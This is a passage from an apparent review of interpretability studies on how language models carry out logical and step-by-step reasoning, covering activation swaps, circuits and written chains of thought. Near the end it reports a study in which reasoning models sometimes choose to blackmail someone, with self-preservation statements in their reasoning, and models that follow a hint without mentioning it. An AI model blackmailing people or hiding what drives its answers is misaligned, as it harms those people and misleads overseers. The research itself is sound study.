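The researchers kept only pairs on which the model answered both versions correctly. When the facts came first, this kept about 76 per cent of the pairs for the Qwen models but only 38 per cent for Llama and 35 per cent for Mistral. Random guessing would keep 25 per cent, so lucky guesses may make up a large part of the Llama and Mistral sets.

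#### Three stages

Chen and colleagues divided each prompt into a block of facts, a block for the expression and a block for the query. One layer at a time, they replaced the attention and MLP outputs in a block with their average over the whole prompt. They then measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer minus that of the other answer. The replacement did the most damage in early layers for the facts block, in middle layers for the expression block and in late layers for the query block.

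This order held for all four models, even when the expression came before the facts in the text. The query's late position follows from the architecture. The facts' position before the expression is more informative, since neither the architecture nor the order of the text requires it.

To follow the changed fact, they restored activations from the original run in the altered run, one token at a time. In the example, the effect moves like this:

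| Layers | Token that matters most | Why restoring it could bring back True |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The truth value of B | It is almost the same as changing the word back to "False" |
| Middle | The last token of the expression | It has received information that depends on B |
| Late | The last token of the query | It holds what the model needs to answer |

The first and last rows had to come out this way, so the middle row is the informative one. It shows that the information gathers at the end of the expression instead of going straight from the fact to the query. Full stops played a similar role in Chauhan and colleagues' work.

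The middle row can't appear when the expression comes first, because everything before the changed fact is identical in both runs. For the same reason, a query placed before the facts can't show an effect, yet the paper reports strong late effects at the query's last token in this order. That token is probably part of the closing instruction to answer True or False.

The truth values can also keep their influence in later layers, which Chen and colleagues call *fact retrospection*. In Qwen3-14B, on two-step problems with the expression first, the effect moves in the middle layers from the truth values to the tokens that name the variables, where it reaches 0.41. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the variables acquiring their values. They call the pattern universal, but the effect at these tokens reaches only 0.15 in Qwen3-8B and is negligible in Mistral. In late layers, the effect of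 the truth values tends to be larger for harder kinds of problem, with an average correlation of 0.45.

#### Many more heads

The researchers sorted influential heads by their attention patterns. *Splitting heads*, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between statements. *Transmission heads*, mostly in middle layers, move information to the end of a block. *Fact-retrieval heads*, in middle and late layers, look back at the words True and False. The last column below shows the effect of removing heads that had no role. The numbers are for Qwen3-14B with the facts first:

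| Heads removed | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Mixture of all three | Random others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.81 | +0.04 |

The contrast with random heads is large but partly circular, because a head was classified only if removing it had already hurt the model's answers. Removing these heads would therefore do more harm than removing others, whatever their roles. The differences between roles are more informative, and splitting heads clearly matter least. In Llama, though, removing any of the three kinds lowered accuracy to the same level, and in Mistral, removing random heads also did serious damage.

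### Why the studies find different orders

Hong and colleagues' circuit processes the rule before the facts, while Chen and colleagues' stages process the facts before the expression. These results are compatible because each trace starts from whatever the researchers changed. Hong and colleagues changed the question, so the first heads they could detect were those that use the question to find a rule. Chen and colleagues changed a fact and followed its effect forwards. A model could process the facts in its early layers and return to them once it has found the rule. Chen and colleagues' fact-retrieval heads also look much like Hong and colleagues' fact-processing heads.

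The number of heads also depends on the method. Chen and colleagues classified 370 heads in Qwen3-8B, about a third of the total, while Hong and colleagues found 13 in Gemma-2-9B. Chen and colleagues counted any head whose removal did enough harm, across many kinds of problem. Hong and colleagues left out heads that do the same work for both questions, including any that process the rules and facts before the question. This difference in method may also explain why MLPs hardly matter in Hong and colleagues' study, whereas Chen and colleagues found the three stages in MLPs as well as in heads.

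In each study, information about how the statements fit together collects at a token before the end, and attention heads at the final position read it from there. This shared pattern doesn't follow from the architecture. In GPT-2 medium, the token is C in the second premise; in Gemma and Mistral, it is the variable in the question; and in Chen and colleagues' models, it is the last token of the expression.

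### From a circuit to a causal model

A circuit is a list of components that carry the difference between two kinds of prompt. A causal model in causal abstraction also specifies which variable each site holds and predicts the answer after every swap. None of the three studies compares the results of its swaps with such a model's predictions.

Kim and colleagues are furthest from establishing a causal abstraction, since their results fit both chaining and elimination. Hong and colleagues come closest, because their experiments with reordered rules, reversed facts and exchanged operators each test a prediction about one step. But they report how far the logits move, not how often the model gives the predicted answer, and a 34 per cent shift might not change any answer. They also don't combine steps from different source inputs, for example by taking the located rule from one and the truth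 values from another, then checking whether the model names the letter that this combination requires.

Chen and colleagues show where information about a fact travels, but not what form it takes. By the time it reaches the end of the expression, the model may have worked out the value of C, or it may have only collected the values of A and B. The two possibilities predict different answers when the source has both a different fact and a different operator. In both pairs below, A and B are true in the base, while A is true and B is false in the source:

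| Expression in the base | Expression in the source | If the site has no influence | If it holds only A and B | If it holds the value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A and B | True | True | False |
| A and B | A or B | True | False | True |

If the site holds only the facts, later layers apply the base's operator to the source's values. In the second pair this gives "True and False", so the answer changes to False. If the site holds the value of C, only the answer to the first pair changes. A site that holds both facts and the operator would also produce the results in the last column. The test can therefore locate the point after which the base's operator no longer matters, but not the exact layer where the model computes C.

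## Comparing models of different sizes

Hong and colleagues found heads for "and" and "or" only in the larger of two Gemma-2 models, but they gave the two models different problems, which may explain the result. The effect of size is often hard to isolate in such comparisons, because a larger model usually also has more layers and higher accuracy, and both can change the result of a swap.

### What a fair comparison needs

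The models should come from one family, with the same basic design and similar training at every size. Chauhan and colleagues' three models, GPT-2, DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma, differ in much more than size. Training can vary even within a family, as it does for the distilled 2B version of Gemma 2.

The inputs and sites should also be the same, which is difficult if the models split text into tokens differently. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared models on lines of verse that end in a comma and a line break. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat these two characters as one token, while Gemma-3 treats them as two. A swap at the token before the line break would replace the last word in Qwen3 but only the comma in Gemma-3.

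Testing models only on problems they answer correctly can still make for an unfair comparison, because more of a small model's correct answers may be guesses. Suppose a small model can solve 20 per cent of a set of two-answer problems and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. A large model solves 92 per cent and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 96 per cent. If a researcher keeps only pairs in which both answers are correct, both models have perfect accuracy on their remaining pairs. But the small model solved both problems in only 11 per cent of its pairs, compared with 92 per cent for the large one. Most of the small model's swaps would then involve at least one lucky guess, and they could fail even if the model uses the right variable whenever it solves a problem. It is safer to choose problems easy enough for the smallest model to get nearly all of them right.

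#### Layer number and relative depth

Suppose a swap stops working at layer 6 in a 12-layer model and at layer 4 in a 24-layer model. The two drops are only two layers apart, but the first comes halfway through the model and the second a sixth of the way. Both scales still put the 24-layer model's drop first. If it came at layer 8 instead, they would disagree about the order:

| Drop | Layer number | Share of depth |
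|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 of 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Layer 4 of 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Layer 8 of 24 | 8 | 33% |

Whether layer number or fraction of total depth is more useful for comparing models depends on what models do with extra layers. If copying a word to the full stop takes a fixed number of layers, it should end at about the same layer number in a larger model. If the larger model instead spreads the same computation over its whole depth, the copying should end at about the same fraction of that depth.

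Papers also differ in whether they number the first layer 0 or 1. If the first layer is layer 0, then layer 6 is the seventh, and the drop in the 12-layer model is at 58 per cent of the depth rather than 50. In an 80-layer model, the same change shifts the result by about one percentage point.

#### Adjusting the score for each model

Two models can have different no-effect baselines on the same problems, because they make different mistakes or because filtering leaves them with different pairs. They can also have different ceilings. A reasonable ceiling is the score the model gets when the researcher makes the change in the text itself. The following score allows for both:

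$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

This is an adaptation for comparing models, not a metric used in the studies below. It has the same form as Mueller and colleagues' measure of a circuit's faithfulness. With made-up numbers, it can reverse a ranking:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| No-effect baseline | 20% | 40% |
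| Ceiling | 60% | 95% |
| IIA | 50% | 70% |
| Normalised score | 75% | 55% |

The large model has the higher IIA, but the swap achieves a larger share of the possible gain over the baseline in the small one. This share, the normalised score, is unreliable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. With a baseline of 20 per cent and a ceiling of 30 per cent, an IIA of 25 per cent gives a normalised score of 50 per cent, but an error of up to three points in the IIA could put the score anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. The baseline, ceiling and IIA should therefore appear next to the normalised score.

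### Entailment from 7 to 70 billion parameters

*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) applied the same kind of swap to four models of very different sizes. The main task was natural-language inference, as in the early BERT studies, but without the "neutral" label. A typical prompt contained 16 solved examples followed by a new pair of sentences. The examples used the labels "true" and "false" in some prompts and unrelated words in others, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false.

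The source used true and false, while the base used cat and dog with different sentences. Suppose the model answers "true" on the source and "dog" on the base. Swapping the activation at the last token can then have three informative results:

| What the activation holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | dog |
| The source's answer, separate from any label word | cat |
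| The source's label word | true |

In Gemma-7B, the answer was mostly "dog" for swaps up to layer 17 and "cat" for swaps in layers 18 to 20. After that, "true" gradually replaced "cat". Thavarasa and Sukumar's if-then-else rules produced a similar sequence, in which the condition came before the answer word.

Tao and colleagues chose the pairs so that the predicted answer always differed from the base's original answer. A swap that has no effect therefore scores zero for every model, although a model that guesses between "cat" and "dog" would still score 50 per cent. They also ran swaps in which both prompts used "true" and "false". They call this their baseline, but it is more like a ceiling, because it shows how well a swap works when the labels don't change.

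These are their results on MultiNLI, a general inference dataset, for which all four models had the same prompt format and number of examples:

| | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 28 | 32 | 46 | 80 |
| Accuracy with true/false | 89% | 84% | 94% | 96% |
| Accuracy with cat/dog | 70% | 69% | 91% | 95% |
| First layer where the swap works | 18 | 15 | 24 | 34 |
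| As a share of depth | 64% | 47% | 52% | 43% |
| Last layer where it works with cat/dog | 20 | 19 | 29 | 52 |
| As a share of depth | 71% | 59% | 63% | 65% |

Llama-3.1-70B is the last of the four to reach a usable answer by layer number but the first by share of depth. On the second measure, the two 7B models differ by 17 percentage points, while Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B differ by only about four, so family seems to matter at least as much as size. Because the four models come from different families and generations, comparing them can't separate the two effects or show that larger models reach the answer relatively earlier.

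The last layer where the swap works also depends on the prompt. In Llama-3.1-70B on RTE, a second inference dataset, it was layer 39 with the labels cat/dog and black/white and layer 52 with all the others, a difference of 16 per cent of the model's depth.

#### What the swap locates

High scores in the middle layers could also occur if the swapped activation contained only the source's sentences and the base run did the inference itself in later layers. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the source a different task, such as detecting negation words, and kept the base on inference. The answers began to follow the source's task at or near the same layers as before, except in Llama-3.1-70B, where two of the four alternative tasks started at layers 40 and 41 instead of 34. The activation must therefore already contain something specific to the source's task. They consider this evidence weaker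 than their main result, partly because the scores varied between tasks. Gemma-7B was also only 58 to 71 per cent accurate on the alternative tasks.

They don't claim that the models carry out logical inference in these layers. When they repeated the main experiment on film reviews and news topics, which aren't logical tasks, the swaps started working at similar depths. In Gemma-7B, the swaps started working at layer 18 on every dataset tested. The sweep therefore seems to show when an answer of any kind is available at the last token. The model may have worked it out earlier at another position.

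Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2026) found a related change in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took activations from a prompt about the sentiment of a text and inserted them while the model processed a multiple-choice question. When they swapped activations in early layers, Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D. When they did so in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The other models behaved similarly. The researchers also used a trained probe that converts each layer's activations into predicted words, and concluded that models usually gather the possible answers in the first half of their layers and choose between them in the second. The swaps support only the first part of this conclusion, because they show which set of answers the model draws on but not how it chooses one.

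### Rhyming in three families

Ma and Rui's study meets more of the conditions for a fair comparison, with 14 models from three families, but its task doesn't test logical reasoning. They asked models to complete rhyming couplets after lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". They replaced the activations at either the line's last word or the line break with those from a source line, which in this example ended in "fear", and counted how often the completed couplet rhymed with the source's word. They used five pairs of prompts and 20 completions per pair.

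The next table shows how often the couplet rhymed with the source after they swapped the last word's activations in all layers at once:

| Family | Rhymes with the source's word |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 1%; 1.7B: 15%; 4B: 42%; 8B: 53%; 14B: 63%; 32B: 76% |
| Gemma-3 | 1B: 37%; 4B: 78%; 12B: 90%; 27B: 85% |
| Llama-3 | 1B: 59%; 3B: 87%; 8B: 79%; 70B: 75% |

Swapping one layer at a time in Qwen3 was effective only from 4B up, and at 4B it reached 48 per cent in the best layer. This threshold doesn't apply to other families. Llama-3 1B scores higher in the table than Qwen3 8B, and the Llama scores don't rise with size beyond 3B.

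The scores aren't adjusted for how often each model rhymes without a swap. Qwen3 0.6B may store the rhyme at the last word but be unable to use it, or it may hardly represent the rhyme. A ceiling for each model would help, and Ma and Rui could calculate it by giving the model the line that ends in "fear" and counting the couplets that rhyme with that word.

#### A route that appears in one model

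Swaps at the line break had almost no effect in 13 of the 14 models. In Gemma-3-27B, swapping all layers changed the rhyme in 67 per cent of completions, and swapping only one layer changed it in up to 63 per cent. The influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Passing the source's rhyme through only these heads changed 57 per cent of the couplets, which was 90 per cent of the effect of swapping the whole activation in the best layer.

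In all three families, probes predicted the rhyme from the line break better as models grew. Yet in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, swapping this information had almost no effect. A researcher who had used only probes might have concluded that all large models plan their rhymes at the line break.

It isn't clear that size explains Gemma's unusual behaviour. The 12B model shows no sign of it, and the study included no Gemma-3 larger than the one that does. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice that model's size, doesn't show it either.

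### Different circuits in the same model

If a researcher finds one circuit in a small model and another in a large one, the difference may come from the search method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much circuits vary when the model and task stay the same. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task, which involves copying rather than logic, was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, so after "A B C D ... A B C" the model should predict D.

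The experiment varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed set. Running a search algorithm three times for each model and set produced 75 circuits. The algorithm removes whichever connections between components have the least measured effect on the output.

The circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens and were systematically larger. But connections found with one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance. Swapping activations between inputs from different bands confirmed that the models' representations were interchangeable. Even repeated searches with the same band found different circuits that performed the same task.

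To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorized pairing. The tests did find circuits with different functions in these models.

A comparison between sizes should include repeated searches for circuits in each model. If two circuits from the same model share only half their connections, a similar overlap between a small and a large model is not evidence that size affects the circuit. Both circuits also need the same scoring rule. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

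Tigges and others (2024) had earlier found consistent circuits across Pythia models of different sizes for sentences like Zhang and Nanda's about John and Mary. Choosing the right name in those sentences isn't a logical deduction either. Consistency across sizes is reassuring, but the newer results mean that we can't tell whether two models use the same procedure just from whether their circuits match.

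### Rules without fixed words

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to logic. The model sees two complete examples of a pattern made from random words and has to finish a third. In the pattern ABA, the third word repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The model has to infer an abstract rule, but it doesn't have to deduce a conclusion from stated premises.

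They identified three types of attention head in Llama3-70B:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the third word of each example find the matching earlier word and record its place in the pattern.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt use those records to predict which place the next word should copy.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the actual word in that place.

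The swaps that support this account can separate a rule from an answer. Suppose the base, shortened to one complete example, is "cup sun cup, hat pen", so the next word should be "hat". Two sources then give opposite predictions:

| Source | Answer on the source | Base's answer if the site holds the rule | Base's answer if the site holds the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun cup cup, pen hat | hat | pen | hat |
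| cup sun cup, pen hat | pen | hat | pen |

The first source changes the rule but keeps the same answer. Swaps from this source pushed the model towards the new answer at the third word in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Swaps from the second source took effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. Removing the most important heads of any one type soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The representations weren't purely abstract, since the first two types of head also carried some information about the particular words.

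The February 2025 version of the study tests only Llama3-70B, so it doesn't show how the three types of head vary with model size. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, a 2026 follow-up, offers some indirect evidence. It found that transformers trained from scratch on such a task also developed symbol abstraction heads, the first of the three types. These heads inferred the rule, but a "rotation mechanism" then applied it to the new example, so the later steps may differ from those in Llama3-70B.

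Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, also place abstract rules in the middle layers. When they wrote a pattern such as ABBA in two vocabularies with no words in common, the two versions produced the most similar activations in those layers. They used probes, comparisons of activations and ablation, which give weaker evidence about whether the model uses a particular rule at a particular site.

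### What carries over between sizes

Only some of these tasks are logical, and the studies with the most models mostly use tasks that aren't:

| Study | Task | Logical? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Entailment, sentiment, news topics | Only entailment | Four, from 7B to 70B |
| Gupta and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions with sentiment swapped in | No | Four, up to 8B |
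| Ma and Rui | Rhyming | No | Fourteen, from 0.6B to 70B |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Copying, subject-verb agreement | No | Five, from 70M to 1.4B |
| Yang and colleagues | Completing an abstract pattern | Partly | Llama3-70B |

The order of steps carries over best across model sizes. All four models that Tao and colleagues studied form an answer independent of the label words before they form the label word. The label word has to come last because it is the output, but the architecture would allow a model to go straight from the sentences to a label word such as "cat" without forming a separate answer first.

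The relative depth at which swaps start to work is only roughly similar across models. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, it ranges from 43 to 64 per cent of the way through, depending on the model. Layer numbers vary more, from 15 to 34, but relative depth still varies too much to predict where to look in a new model, so a researcher would have to repeat the layer-by-layer sweep.

The claim that the same components reappear has less support. Kim and colleagues found similar suppression patterns in several sizes of GPT-2. This is the closest evidence here to a comparison of sizes within one family on a logical task, but those models differed greatly in accuracy. Gemma-3-27B's route through the line break also shows that a large model can use components differently from its smaller relatives.

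Similar behaviour is weak evidence that two models share a mechanism. Gemma-3-12B and 27B both change their rhyme when a researcher swaps the activations at the last word in every layer, but only 27B also changes its rhyme when the swap is at the line break.

### The largest models tested

The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download them, but swapping activations in them takes a lot of memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, and Yang and colleagues needed two 80-gigabyte GPUs. To limit the computation, Tao and colleagues used at most 300 test examples from each dataset. They also note that their findings may not apply to *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs.

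More computing power wouldn't help outsiders study closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the companies give users access only to inputs and outputs, not to activations. The companies' own researchers can study the activations. Ma and Rui cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and others at Anthropic, who found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes at the line break. Gemma-3-27B, whose activations outsiders can access, also does this.

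## Reasoning written out in steps

Most of the experiments so far stop at the first token of the answer. Many models now write a *chain of thought* first, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, and developers train *reasoning models* specifically to do this at length. With a second rule, the Harry problem takes two steps:

> Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Round people are kind. Is Harry kind?

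A model might write: "Harry is tall, so he is round. Round people are kind, so he is kind. The answer is True."

In a single pass, an intermediate conclusion is available only to layers deeper than the one that computes it. But once a conclusion such as "round" is in the text, it enters the model at the first layer like any other word, and every layer can use it for the next deduction. Locating where a model applies a rule therefore requires identifying the written step as well as the layer and token position. The same conclusion can also be present in the sentence that states it, in the activations at that sentence, and implicitly in the premises, from which the model can derive it again.

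### Three ways to test one sentence

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the first written sentence, "Harry is tall, so he is round", matters for the answer. There are at least three experiments to choose from:

| Experiment | What the researcher does | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Replaces the activation at the written "round" with the one at "cold" from a problem where tall people are cold, and leaves the text alone | Later computation uses what this site holds |
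| Edit | Changes the written sentence to "Harry is tall, so he is cold" and lets the model continue | The model relies on the written conclusion even when the premises contradict it |
| Resample | Deletes the sentence and lets the model write on from that point, many times | Writing this sentence leads to different answers than what the model would otherwise have written |

Editing or resampling a written step can fail to reveal that the model's answer depends on it. If "Harry is round" is changed to "Harry is cold", a model that checks its work may correct the error and give the same answer, even though it normally depends on the sentence. If the sentence is removed and the rest is resampled, the model may nearly always write "Harry is round" a sentence or two later, so the removal hardly affects the answer although the conclusion is essential.

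Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score a sentence $S$ by how far its absence shifts the distribution of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer without } S)\ \|\ p(\text{answer with } S)\,\big]$$

The first distribution counts only continuations that begin with a sentence that has a different meaning. For example, suppose the answer is True in 95 per cent of continuations with the original sentence and Unknown in the rest. The sentence's importance is 0.02 if the answer is True in 90 per cent of continuations without it, and 0.83 if the answer is True in only 50 per cent.

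The score depends on how one decides whether two sentences differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues convert sentences to vectors and count a pair as different if its similarity is below the median for their data. This may work less well for logic, where sentences with opposite meanings, such as "Harry is round" and "Harry is not round", can share almost all their words.

### Swaps during step-by-step reasoning

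In 2023, Tan applied causal abstraction to written reasoning about arithmetic problems. According to *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), Tan showed that answers depend at least partly on the information in the written steps.

Dutta and colleagues studied deduction by giving Llama-2 7B problems about invented creatures, so that it couldn't rely on general knowledge. In one problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. It writes five short sentences, and the researchers divided this process into ten subtasks: five decisions about what to write next, three acts of copying, and two inferences ("Max is a tumpus" and "Max is bright").

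Researchers used activation patching to score attention heads for each kind of subtask, expecting to find three separate circuits. But the sets of heads overlapped heavily, and the heads chosen for inference could do all ten subtasks. About 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to keep over 90 per cent of its accuracy.

The heads that write each subtask's answer all appear from about the 16th layer on, halfway through the model. Earlier heads mostly move information between related names. A probe for whether two names are related worked best in layers 10 to 15 and got worse after that. This mid-depth change recurs in every subtask, so it seems to come from how the model produces a token rather than from a particular stage of the deduction.

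The source of the answer does vary with the step. In the first four subtasks, the model has to take the answer from the question or the solved examples in the prompt. For the two inferences, some attention heads collect it from text the model has just written while others still draw on the question, so the model has parallel routes to the same word. Dutta and colleagues traced these routes by examining attention patterns and decoding head outputs into words. This is weaker evidence than swapping the written conclusion and correctly predicting the model's next one.

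#### Moving one written step into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran a more direct test on 1,319 school arithmetic problems. They had a model solve each problem step by step and saved the activations. They then asked it to answer the same problem without showing any steps, replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with one from the written solution, and let the model continue.

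| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems that at least one swap solves | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Success rate of swaps from the first quarter of the solution | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Success rate of swaps from the last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% |

The third row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tried every token in about half the layers. For a 150-token solution, there are about 2,400 chances of a right answer from Llama. The success rates are more informative, and they are well above direct accuracy for Llama but only slightly above it for late swaps in Qwen. When the researchers replaced the activations behind successful swaps with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 per cent of those swaps still led to the right answer.

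Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single activations can carry enough information to solve the problem, even when the written solution was wrong. But after a successful swap the model often writes out its reasoning despite being told not to, so the activation may transfer little more than the tendency to reason step by step. That would explain why swaps from verbs worked in 42 to 47 per cent of cases but swaps from the numbers in a calculation in only 12 to 13 per cent, and why swaps from early tokens, which precede most of the calculation, work best.

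Using an activation from a different problem's solution would help to separate these explanations. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used this control in a related experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They took the outputs of attention heads from a written solution and inserted them at the point where a direct-answer run was about to give its answer. They measured the effect on the next token, so the model had no room to write out steps. Inserting the outputs of single heads had little effect. Sets of heads moved the prediction towards the one the model makes after reasoning, and sets from another problem did so too, though less, so some of what the heads carry is not specific to the problem being solved.

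The sample was only 32 problems, of which the model solved 21 with written steps. Zeroing one set of selected heads reduced this to none, while zeroing randomly chosen heads left 12 correct. But zeroing heads selected by their response to random activations left only 4 correct, so much of the damage may come from zeroing sensitive heads. With a second selection method, the corresponding figures were 2 and 9.

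Neither study used a specialised reasoning model, but *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) studies them. In one experiment, the researchers deleted a single step from a model's reasoning, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced the step's activations with an average over several contexts. The effects of these four interventions were highly correlated, so the researchers couldn't use them to sort steps by function. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can usually recover the answer from its other steps.

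### Which sentences steer the answer

Resampling gets around some of this redundancy because it lets the rest of the text change too. Bogdan and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason by imitating its R1 model. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solves 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and they generated 100 continuations at each sentence.

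They compared this with an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. Forced answers change most after calculations, while resampled answers change most after sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, such as a decision to recheck something. The two results are compatible because a calculation supplies the number the model needs, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost inevitable.

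In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes three bits instead of four. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of ending at 19 rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

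The researchers also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for later sentences. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. Blocking also puts the model in an unfamiliar state, much as zeroing an activation does.

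#### When a deleted idea comes back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem that an idea can return after the sentence expressing it is deleted. They resampled until the sentence's content stayed out of the text, and called the number of attempts the sentence's *resilience*. Their main test was a scenario in which four reasoning models sometimes choose to blackmail someone. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the decision more.

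They also compared edits with resampling by inserting sentences that expressed, for instance, doubt or an ethical concern. Some were written by hand or taken from other texts, and others were picked from what the model itself might have written at that point. The model's own sentences changed the decision much more than the outside ones. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the outside sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11 per cent of the model's own. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a written step doesn't matter. However, these experiments tested decisions rather than deductions, and a false step in a proof may be easier to spot than an outside sentence about ethics.

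Macar and colleagues also transplanted text from one run to another, which they compare to activation patching. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and collected 40 solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, together with the first few sentences of those solutions. The more sentences they transplanted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence caused a sharp increase. The hint's influence was spread over many sentences, so a search for a single step that carries it would have failed.

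#### Does the model need the steps at all?

A model can also write valid steps after it has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a logical deduction problem in which a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote six steps while its commitment to the answer did not change. In a mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B's commitment rose from 0 to 1 between the second and third steps. Single examples can't show how common either pattern is.

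*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes three conditions for accepting the claim that the reasoning happens in the written text. Changing a relevant step should systematically change the answer, adding the same amount of text without that content should not have the same effect, and the model should commit to its answer as the text develops, not before. None of the studies above meets all three conditions for a logical task.

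### Steps that leave no text

Some experimental models take extra steps without writing words. After reading the problem $x$, such a model feeds its final activation back in as the next input. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), each *latent thought* $h_t$ produces the next input by

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x), e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

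where $F_\theta$ is the model, $E$ turns the problem's tokens into vectors, and $g$ either leaves the activation as it is or applies a learned transformation. There are no sentences to edit or resample, so researchers have to look inside.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer model with six latent steps using CODI, a method in which the model learns from a version of itself that writes out every intermediate result. Its task was to start with one number, then repeatedly multiply by the next number and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. From 3, 4 and 5, it should get 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which has remainder 16.

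Researchers altered one input and restored activations from the original run. When they altered the second number, restoring the activation after layer 2 at the marker that opens the latent steps recovered every correct answer. Restoring the first latent step worked about 80 per cent of the time, and restoring the second about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. Restoring later steps had no effect. When they altered the third number, restoring any of the six latent steps didn't help, but restoring the activation after layer 2 at the marker before the answer always did. The model evidently computes the intermediate result, 13, early in its latent steps, sends the third number, 5, directly to the answer, and combines them there.

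A tool that decodes activations into words could read the intermediate result at all six latent steps, but swaps worked only at the first two. The later copies may still matter, because when Liang and Pan let the answer marker draw on only one latent position, any one of the first four was enough to preserve most of the accuracy. A swap at the third or fourth probably fails because the earlier positions still hold the original number.

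#### Where the model skips steps

With three rounds of multiplication, the model formed both intermediate results. With four or more, Liang and Pan could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate results, even in problems with 31 rounds. Giving the model up to 20 latent steps didn't reliably make it work through more intermediate results.

The proposed explanation is that the model can skip early rounds because the last few numbers largely determine the answer. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives the same result for 3, 8 and 13, so it erases most of the information from earlier rounds. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way. In a long problem, fewer than one round on average follows the last such loss.

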